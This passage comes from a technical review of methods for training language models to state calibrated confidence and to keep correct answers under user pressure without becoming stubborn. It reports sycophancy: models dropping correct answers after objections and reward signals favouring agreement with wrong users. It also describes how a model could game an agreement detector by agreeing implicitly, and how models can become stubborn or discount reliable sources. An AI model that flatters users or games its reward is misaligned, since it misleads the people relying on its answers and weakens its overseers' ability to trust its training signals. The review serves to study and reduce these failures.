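PPO-M retrains the reward model on pairs of replies that raters had already compared. It attaches a high and a low confidence score to copies of each reply, and teaches the reward model to prefer the high score on the better reply ($y_c$) and the low score on the worse one ($y_r$). With $h$ for high, $l$ for low and $\sigma$ for the function that turns a difference in reward into a probability, the training loss for each pair is

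$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr)$$

By contrast, the linear correction of reward models described earlier removes the penalty on hedges without teaching when a hedge is deserved.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It deletes the confidence score from the reply, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards. The final reward is

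$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 3, a reply worth 4 earns 4.8 when it states 90% and 3.2 when it states 10%. For a reply worth 2, stating 90% earns 1.2 and stating 10% earns 2.8.

The table gives results for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) when it answered CommonsenseQA questions without reasoning first:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
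|---|---|---|
| Example responses only | 71.8% | 20.8 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6 |

PPO-C's low calibration error probably comes mostly from lowering the model's confidence overall. Under both PPO-C and ordinary PPO, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 58% of the time. On school mathematics problems that had to be answered without writing out any steps, the PPO-C model was right about 10% of the time and had a calibration error of 80 points.

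PPO-C isn't a proper scoring rule. Its reward is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so a model earns the most by stating 100% when it expects an above-average reply and 0% when it expects a below-average one, even if its actual confidence is 70%. PPO-M also trains only the direction of the stated confidence, high for better replies and low for worse ones.

A more serious problem for submissiveness is that both methods treat whatever raters or the reward model prefer as the better reply, and reward models too often prefer agreement with a user who is wrong. If "You're right, the capital of Australia is Sydney" scores above average, PPO-C will give the model extra reward for saying it confidently. RLCR avoids this because its reward depends on whether the answer is right.

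### MTCal, a calibrator outside the model

Another approach leaves the language model as it is and trains a separate classifier to judge its answers. Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with this approach, using a classifier as large as the model itself. The classifier did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 7 points against RLCR's 3. On mathematics it had the same calibration error as RLCR and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it was less accurate on unfamiliar subjects.

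Zhang and colleagues, who found that calibration gets worse after persuasion, built a much smaller calibrator for conversations. MTCal is a two-layer network that reads the language model's hidden states (its internal activations). At each turn it works as follows:

1. Take the hidden states from the model's last layer, one list for each token.
2. Average them into a single list.
3. Feed that list to the network, which outputs a confidence.

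The researchers sort the answers from each turn into bins by likelihood and use each bin's accuracy as the training target. If second-turn answers in the 80–90% bin were right half the time, the network learns to assign such answers a confidence of about 50%. The loss is the squared difference between the network's output and the target, averaged over the turns of each conversation. Training updates only the small network, and 800 questions from each question set were enough.

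The simulated users sent messages such as "Are you certain about that?" and "That is a stupid response! Think before you answer." The table compares calibration errors for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on TriviaQA, in percentage points:

| Source of confidence | First answer | After one objection |
|---|---|---|
| Number stated by the model | 22.0 | 41.7 |
| Likelihood | 6.4 | 26.4 |
| Calibrator trained on all turns pooled | 6.6 | 21.3 |
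| MTCal | 5.0 | 2.3 |

The second-turn error was 26.4 points with likelihood and 2.3 with MTCal. Comparison with the pooled version shows that most of this gain comes from fitting each turn separately. The Brier score over all turns improved much less, from 0.222 to 0.200. Giving every answer 50% confidence would score 0.25. The improvement was probably smaller because right and wrong answers in the same bin share a training target, so MTCal learns more about how reliable a group of answers is than about which of them are wrong.

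In one of the conversations, the model correctly names Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster. MTCal's confidence score rises from 65% to 75% as the model keeps this answer through two objections, then falls to 44% when the model switches to Henry of Grosmont. The model's reply gives only the new name, so a user would see the drop in confidence only if the interface displayed MTCal's score. The answer would still be wrong.

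MTCal would also be overconfident after real objections if real users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Its simulated users objected to both alike, so their objections were not evidence that an answer was wrong. If real users object three times as often to wrong answers, as in the earlier Bayesian example, an answer that the model keeps after an objection and MTCal rates 75% likely to be right would be right only 50% of the time. A developer would have to refit the network to conversations with real users, or with simulated users who object about as selectively.

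MTCal needs a model's hidden states, which outside researchers usually can't get for closed models, though the companies behind those models could provide them. It also gives one number per reply, which suits short answers better than a page with many claims.

### ConfChat, which changes the answer

Zhang and colleagues also use MTCal's output to choose the model's words. Their method, ConfChat, takes the five most probable next tokens and scores each by combining its probability $\hat p$ with MTCal's confidence $c$:

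$$s=0.4\,\hat p+0.6\,c$$

After the first turn, it also scores candidates as if the model were answering the original question again. A token that appears in both sets of candidates gets the sum of its two scores, and the token with the highest total wins. Here is an invented example, treating each city as one token, in which a user has insisted on Sydney:

| Candidate | First-turn $\hat p$, $c$ | First-turn score | Later $\hat p$, $c$ | Later score | Total |
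|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| Sydney | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

On the later scores alone, the model would have switched to Sydney. The first-turn score keeps it at Canberra.

ConfChat raised accuracy on first answers by an average of 1.3%. Under repeated persuasion, its accuracy stayed fairly stable and higher than with the two alternatives, although Zhang and colleagues show the later turns only as curves. One alternative reminded the model to be wary of misleading users. The other, which worked better than the reminder, inserted the likelihood of each earlier answer into the conversation for the model to read.

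This is evidence that calibrated confidence can reduce harmful reversals, but ConfChat might also make a model stubborn. If the first answer had been wrong and the user's suggestion right, the same arithmetic in the table would have kept the wrong answer. The test never had users supply known corrections. The only message that named an answer used one of the wrong options from the question set or an alternative written by another model. Accuracy could therefore have stayed stable even if ConfChat ignored good and bad suggestions alike.

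### Does calibration training change yielding?

Nobody seems to have tested whether a model keeps its right answers when a user objects, for the methods that train the model itself. The papers led by Damani, Wang, Tan and Finlay all report results on single questions, with no user who objects. Leng and colleagues also used MT-Bench, which has follow-up questions, but it scores the general quality of replies and not whether a model keeps its right answers.

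A model can be perfectly calibrated on its first answers and still abandon every correct one when users object. Its calibration also may not carry over to its replies to objections. RLCR's calibration error was seven times as large on unfamiliar subjects as on HotpotQA, and disputed answers may be just as unfamiliar to a model trained only on first answers.

Calibration after the user's objection wouldn't be enough either. A model that replied "The capital is Sydney, and I'm 2% confident" would be well calibrated if such answers were right 2% of the time. The squared penalty alone would not discourage this reply, but the point for a right answer would. If RLCR's reward applied to the reply after the objection, keeping Canberra at 97% confidence would earn about 0.94 on average, while switching to Sydney at 2% would earn almost nothing. Under the same reward, switching would earn more when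 the user was right.

Stating a confidence is also different from deciding what to do with it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that confidence scores like RLCR's need an external rule to turn them into a choice between answering and abstaining. The paper trains models to make that choice themselves, according to a confidence target in the prompt. Keeping or withdrawing a disputed answer is a similar choice, and a model might state the right confidence and still choose badly.

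Calibration training could make models yield to users either more or less. Showing models the likelihood of their earlier answers helped them, which suggests that a model that can see it gave "Canberra" with 97% confidence might be more likely to keep that answer. But if models associate doubt with deference, as assumed in the earlier hedging example, practice in stating low confidence might make them give in more. Sahoo tested only the reverse, whether training a model to yield damages its calibration, and found no significant change.

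It is also unknown whether any of this training changes how models word their answers. RLCR puts the confidence number in a separate field, which an interface could hide, and the sentence above it might still read "The answer is X". The instructions in the MTCal experiments allowed only a phrase of one to four words, which left the models almost no room to hedge.

Some of these questions would take little work to answer. Damani and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could dispute right and wrong answers from the RLCR and correctness-only versions, then compare how often each version changes its answer and what confidence it states afterwards. The two versions were almost equally accurate on HotpotQA, so a difference in how often they yield would be easier to interpret.

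## Training resistance to pressure without stubbornness

Training has to reward a model for making good changes to its answers as well as for resisting bad ones. Training it to ignore users is the simplest way to stop it from giving in to them, but it would then also keep the mistakes they try to correct.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI (2025) addresses sycophancy and uncertainty in separate sections of the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the section on sycophancy, OpenAI asks that the facts in a reply not depend on how the user phrases the question, and that the model not change its stance "solely to agree with the user". In the section on uncertainty, it asks the model to express doubt whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, especially if a wrong answer could cause serious harm.

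The section on uncertainty also ranks outcomes as Fein and colleagues do, from a confident right answer down to a confident wrong one, with "no answer" in the middle. Preference training can work against this ranking. In the earlier illustration, where yielding earned a point and hedging lost one, the worst kind of reply ("You're right, the capital is Sydney") increased the most.

The Spec gives less guidance on when a model should change its answer. The word "solely" leaves room for a model to change its stance for a reason, but none of the three examples in the sycophancy section has a user correcting a factual mistake. In an example elsewhere in the Spec, a user insists that the Earth is flat. The recommended reply is that the scientific consensus is otherwise and that the model isn't there to persuade anyone. The model keeps its position without arguing for it, which is appropriate when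 the user has given no evidence.

OpenAI asks models to express uncertainty by default in ordinary language rather than percentages, so a model trained to state accurate confidence figures would still have to learn to put them into words.

A new version followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how it was reorganised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the old and new versions "philosophically and practically similar", but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. When a user disputes an answer,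 the difficult cases are those where the model is 60% or 80% sure and the user might well be right.

OpenAI's published test results don't show whether its models have both traits. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) scored models on 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Spec. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. But the test averages fewer than three prompts per part, and it combines the results for sycophancy and uncertainty into one section score. A model could improve on one and get worse on the other without changing that score.

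In a post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic defines sycophancy as telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. This covers flattery and dropping a correct answer to please the user. It doesn't cover a model that yields because it gives the user's claim too much weight as evidence, although the resulting answer is just as wrong.

### Training models to disregard opinions

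In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues proposed an early training remedy in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They took claims from standard language tasks and added an invented user's opinion to each. The user's opinion was random, and the correct response depended only on whether the claim was true. They also removed claims that the model couldn't already judge correctly. After brief training on these examples, models followed users' opinions less on new prompts.

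The method teaches the model that users' opinions are random, which is true of the training examples but not of real users. When opinions are random, users object to right and wrong answers equally often, so the likelihood ratio of an objection is 1 and the model should ignore it. In the earlier Bayesian example, users objected three times as often to wrong answers, so a model that was 60% sure should have withdrawn its answer after an objection, but a model that had learned to treat every opinion as random would keep it.

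Removing the claims that the model couldn't judge makes this worse in one respect, because it removes every case in which listening to the user would have helped. Removing them still has a good purpose, since a model can't learn to prefer the truth to the user's opinion if it doesn't know the truth.

More recently, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 with data on relationship guidance and reports that its rate of sycophancy on that subject was half that of Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell in other areas, which suggests that developers don't need separate training data for every subject. But the two models may differ in other ways, and a model can become less sycophantic by becoming either more selective or more stubborn. Opus 5 adopted only 27% of suggestions from credible sources in the earlier experiment, which shows why developers should measure stubbornness as well as sycophancy.

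### Rewarding good changes of answer

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2025), Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tried to train both skills together. They had language models argue with each other about questions with known answers, and branched the dialogues into trees of possible continuations. Accepting the other side's argument led to a right answer in some cases and a wrong one in others. They then used preference training to favour the better reply in each case.

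Models trained only to resist persuasion did poorly when they should have changed their answers, and those trained only to accept it did poorly at resisting. Training on both gave the best overall results on a mixture of good and bad persuasion. This is direct evidence that adding good persuasion to the training data reduces the harm from training only to resist.

Training data that includes both correct and mistaken challenges may still teach the wrong habits if their proportions are unrealistic. Suppose half of the challenged answers in training are wrong, compared with only a quarter in the earlier example of a model that was 90% sure. A model trained on this data could learn to overestimate how often users are right. Its uncertainty about each answer would correct for some of this, but only if it had learned to use that uncertainty.

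### A penalty on agreement

Developers can also change the reward. In their work on how RLHF amplifies sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues try to stop preference training from increasing agreement with false claims while changing as little else as possible. From all possible trained models that agree with a false claim no more often than the starting model did, they choose the one closest to the model that ordinary preference training would produce. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

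The solution is ordinary preference training with a fixed amount $\lambda$ subtracted from the reward of every reply that agrees with the false claim. In the earlier notation, where $A$ is 1 for an agreeing reply and 0 for a correction, the new probabilities are proportional to

$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta\,(r(x,y)-\lambda A)}$$

The size of the penalty follows from a short calculation. Preference training multiplies the probability of agreeing replies by an average weight $m_1$, and that of corrections by an average weight $m_0$. The penalty multiplies the first weight by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. Agreement stays at its original share when the two weights are equal, or $m_1e^{-\beta\lambda}=m_0$, which gives

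$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

If the reward already favours corrections, $\lambda$ is zero and training proceeds as usual.

In the earlier invented example, where yielding to the user earned +1 and hedging earned −1, this gives a penalty of 0.86. The table shows how often the model gives each reply when a user disputes a correct answer.

| Reply | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with the penalty |
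|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the answer, plainly | 40% | 33% | 51% |
| Keeps the answer, with a hedge | 20% | 6% | 9% |
| Yields, plainly | 20% | 45% | 29% |
| Yields, with a hedge | 20% | 16% | 11% |

The penalty on yielding returns it to its original rate of 40%, but hedging still falls from 40% to 20%, slightly further than it would have without the penalty. Correcting the reward for submissiveness doesn't remove the penalty on expressed doubt, so developers would have to correct that separately.

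The penalty also guarantees only that agreement won't increase. It doesn't reduce the agreement that was there at the start. Before preference training, the small open models tested by Yang and colleagues already gave up more than half of their correct answers after rebuttals. For models like these, preventing an increase would leave most of the problem in place.

### What the penalty needs to know

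To apply the penalty, a developer needs a way to recognise agreement, a way to tell which user claims are false, and estimates of $m_1$ and $m_0$.

To train resistance without stubbornness, developers need to know which claims are false. The measure of agreement doesn't depend on whether a claim is true, so the method has to apply the penalty only to prompts that contain a false claim. Suppose a developer mistakenly applies the 0.86 penalty to prompts where the user is right as well. If the reward doesn't favour either reply, a model that would otherwise accept 60% of correct suggestions would accept only 39%. Developers can avoid this in subjects with known answers by building prompts from true and false claims, but in ordinary conversation they often don't know who is right.

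Estimating the two weights for every prompt would require many sampled replies, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a version with a single penalty for agreeing with any false claim. This keeps agreement from rising on average, though it can still rise on some prompts. Suppose a model starts by agreeing with each of two false claims 20% of the time, and the reward favours agreement by 2 points on the first claim and is neutral on the second. With $\beta=1$, a shared penalty of about 1.3 keeps the average at 20%, but agreement rises to 34% on the first claim and falls to 6% on the second.

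Developers could use a language model judge, a small trained classifier, or a probe that reads the model's internal activations to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted such an agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy when they sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one. This result supports the general approach, but the claim that the derived penalty does the least damage to other abilities remains untested.

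Training a model against a detector also encourages it to find the detector's mistakes. Agreement is often implicit, and Shapira and colleagues note that neutrality can be hard to tell from soft endorsement. A model might stop writing "You're right" and instead help the user plan a trip to "the capital, Sydney". A detector could also mistake "I may be mistaken, but I still think it's Canberra" for partial agreement, in which case the penalty would discourage honest doubt.

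### Settling the verdict before the tone

A different approach is to separate what a model concludes from how it words the conclusion. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* tested this on moral advice, with Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Telling the models to be more receptive had also made them more deferential. Instead, each model wrote its reply as usual, then called a tool that rewrote the reply to be more receptive while staying faithful to the original judgment.

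*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* scores a case 1 if the user's own account gets a more lenient verdict than a neutral one, 0 if it gets a harsher verdict, and 0.5 if the verdicts match. The average scores were:

| Model | Usual reply | Told to be receptive | Rewritten after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

A score of 0.56 means the verdicts that became more lenient outnumbered those that became harsher by 12 in every 100 cases. With the rewriting method, the scores stayed close to their starting values. Receptiveness still rose by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 2.1 for Gemini, measured against the variation among human comments.

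The method preserves the model's first judgment, whether good or bad. Both models were already close to 0.5, so their usual replies contained little deference of this kind. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56 without special instructions, and rewriting its replies faithfully would presumably keep that bias. The model would have to reach its first judgment without being swayed by the user.

Judging the case before choosing a tone also helps a model avoid stubbornness. If a user adds that a friend missed her birthday dinner because he was in hospital, the model should judge the case again and then choose its tone. A model anchored to its earlier verdict would only repeat an outdated answer more kindly.

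A fixed verdict also doesn't guarantee well-calibrated wording. Hedging is a sign of receptiveness, so a rewrite could add "I think" to a conclusion the model has no reason to doubt. The researchers checked whether the verdict moved toward the user, but not whether the hedges matched the chance of error. To protect both traits, the model would have to settle its confidence along with its verdict, and the rewrite would have to change neither.

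This experiment also didn't train any models. The researchers couldn't adjust the closed models' weights through public interfaces, and the open model they considered was already highly receptive. Developers could train a model to imitate the rewritten replies, but the warmth experiment is a reason to test for side effects. Its training replies were meant to keep the facts unchanged, and the models still became less accurate.

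### Why resisting users can mean ignoring experts

The earlier experiment by Shapira and colleagues also tested remedies that need no training and so don't reward good updates. When these remedies made a model follow users less, they usually made it follow credible sources less too. The remedies were system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation) that warned against sycophancy and, on two small open models, activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal activations. The system prompts mentioned only users, but models that received them also adopted fewer suggestions from experts, textbooks and tools.

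The correlations between the two reductions (0.87 and 0.90) show that they went together, but not how much responsiveness to credible sources was lost. If three remedies cut the adoption of users' suggestions by 10, 20 and 30 points, and the adoption of credible sources' suggestions by 1, 2 and 3 points, the correlation would be perfect even though the second loss was small. The harm from that loss also depends on how reliable the sources are. Half of the suggestions were wrong, so a model that rejected more of them avoided some mistakes. But the prompts described the sources as reliable, and a model that discounts such sources will do worse wherever the description is accurate.

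The earlier account of leads and pushes helps to explain the pattern. Suppose a model prefers its own answer by a lead of 2, a user's claim exerts a push of 2.5 and a textbook's claim a push of 4. At first, both change the answer. A remedy could reduce all pushes by the same proportion:

| Reduction in every push | User's push | Textbook's push | Result with a lead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 4.0 | Follows both |
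| 40% | 1.5 | 2.4 | Follows only the textbook |
| 60% | 1.0 | 1.6 | Follows neither |

Training that reduces every push equally can therefore help in moderation if the model already gives better sources much more weight. If the user's push were 2.5 and the textbook's 2.7, almost no amount of this training would make the model resist the user but still accept the textbook's correction. Making the model surer of its answers has the same effect, because it raises the lead that every source has to overcome. To become more selective in general, the model has to give less weight specifically to unsupported claims.

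The trade-off may have deeper causes than blunt instructions. The pruning experiment suggested that yielding to users and updating from reliable sources depend on some of the same parts of the model, so training that only suppresses one is likely to damage the other.

However, the trade-off isn't inevitable, because a model can process everyone's claims with the same components and still learn to weigh them differently. In the earlier trivia experiment, Phi-4 accepted 50 correct suggestions and only 8 wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 5 distinguished much more sharply between users and credible sources than Opus 5 did, although it yielded too often to both. None of the remedies that Shapira and colleagues tested rewarded a model for accepting a good correction, so their results provide little evidence about what such a reward could achieve. They call separating the two behaviours an open goal and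 expect it to need targeted training that changes how models represent them.

Stengel-Eskin et al.'s results suggest that rewarding good corrections can help. But their experiment measured only answers, and a full solution would also have to protect the model's expressed confidence from pressure.

### A proposal for training both traits

The following proposal has not been tested. It trains the model on conversations in which users are sometimes right, and gives separate rewards for the model's final answer and for its confidence.

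The training would start from questions with known answers. For each question, the developer would record the model's first answer, then continue the conversation in several versions. In each, a simulated user would make an irrelevant remark, object without giving a reason, suggest a wrong answer, or suggest the right one. Some suggestions would come with a reason the model can check, and others with a claim of expertise. The simulated users should object to right and wrong answers about as often as real users do, because the model will learn from them how likely an objection is to mean that its answer is wrong.

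The developer would then estimate how likely each candidate answer is to be right, given the information available to the model at that point. One way is to group similar conversations and count how often the model's original answer was right. If it was right in 75% of conversations with the same initial confidence and the same kind of objection, the estimate for that answer is 75%. Judging replies against this estimate avoids penalizing the model for a reasonable change of answer that turns out to be wrong.

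Call the estimate for the model's final answer $P^*$, and the confidence that its reply conveys $q$. The reward has two parts:

$$R=\underbrace{P^*}_{\text{answer}}-\underbrace{w\,(q-P^*)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The first part is highest when the model chooses the best-supported answer, whether or not that means agreeing with the user. The second is zero when the confidence is right, and the weight $w$ sets how much it counts. Suppose $w=1$ and a user disputes an answer in one of two ways. A bare suggestion leaves the original answer 75% likely and the user's alternative 20% likely. A suggestion with a sound reason makes them 5% and 90% likely. The rewards are:

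| Reply | After a bare suggestion | After a sound reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original, 75% sure | 0.75 | −0.44 |
| Keeps the original, 95% sure | 0.71 | −0.76 |
| Switches, 20% sure | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Switches, 90% sure | −0.29 | 0.90 |

If the user suggests a different answer without giving a reason, the best reply keeps the original answer and admits some doubt, but if the user gives a sound reason, the best reply accepts the correction with confidence. A model that always resisted would lose heavily in the second case, and one that always gave in confidently would lose in the first.

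Raising $w$ would put more emphasis on confidence without making it worthwhile to abandon the best-supported answer. That answer always earns the most because an honest reply has no confidence penalty at any level of doubt. The earlier calibration reward can't guarantee this, because it penalises even honest uncertainty. However, the proposed reward depends on good estimates of $P^*$. If the developer groups conversations too coarsely, the model will learn to treat strong and weak reasons alike.

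The confidence $q$ should come from the wording of the reply, so that training affects what users read. A separate judge could estimate $q$, as in the Pander Score, with regular checks against human readers. Politeness would not increase the reward. Developers who want a more receptive tone could add it afterwards with a rewrite that preserves the answer and the confidence.

### Controls for spillover

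To find out whether training one trait changes the other, developers should train four copies of the same model on the same conversations and vary only the rewards, so that one copy is rewarded for the first trait, one for the second, one for both and one for neither. The copy with neither reward could learn to imitate the replies it gave before this training, which would show the effect of further training alone.

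| Rewards | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Confidence only | More correct answers abandoned after bare objections |
| Answer only | Worse calibration, or fewer hedges on answers that are likely to be wrong |
| Both | Fewer correct suggestions accepted, or a loss on either trait compared with the copies trained on one reward |
| Neither | Changes caused by the extra training itself |

The copy trained only on confidence should be rewarded only for its first answers, before the user has replied. Otherwise its training would include objections, and any change in how readily it yields could come from practice with them instead of from learning to express doubt.

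The comparisons should use questions on which the copies were equally accurate and equally confident before the user objected. Otherwise, a copy that had only become more confident about everything would give up fewer answers and could be mistaken for one that had learned to resist pressure. The tests should also include three kinds of messages absent from the training: a user's wish for a particular answer, flattery, and a contradiction from a reliable source. A model that had only learned to recognise the simulated users would do well on familiar objections but poorly on these messages.

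Opinions and personal advice are harder to include because there is no agreed $P^*$ to reward. Developers could leave them out of training and use them as a further test. If a model trained on factual disputes became more independent in moral advice, its verdicts should depend less on whose side of the story it hears, but still change when the user adds a relevant fact.
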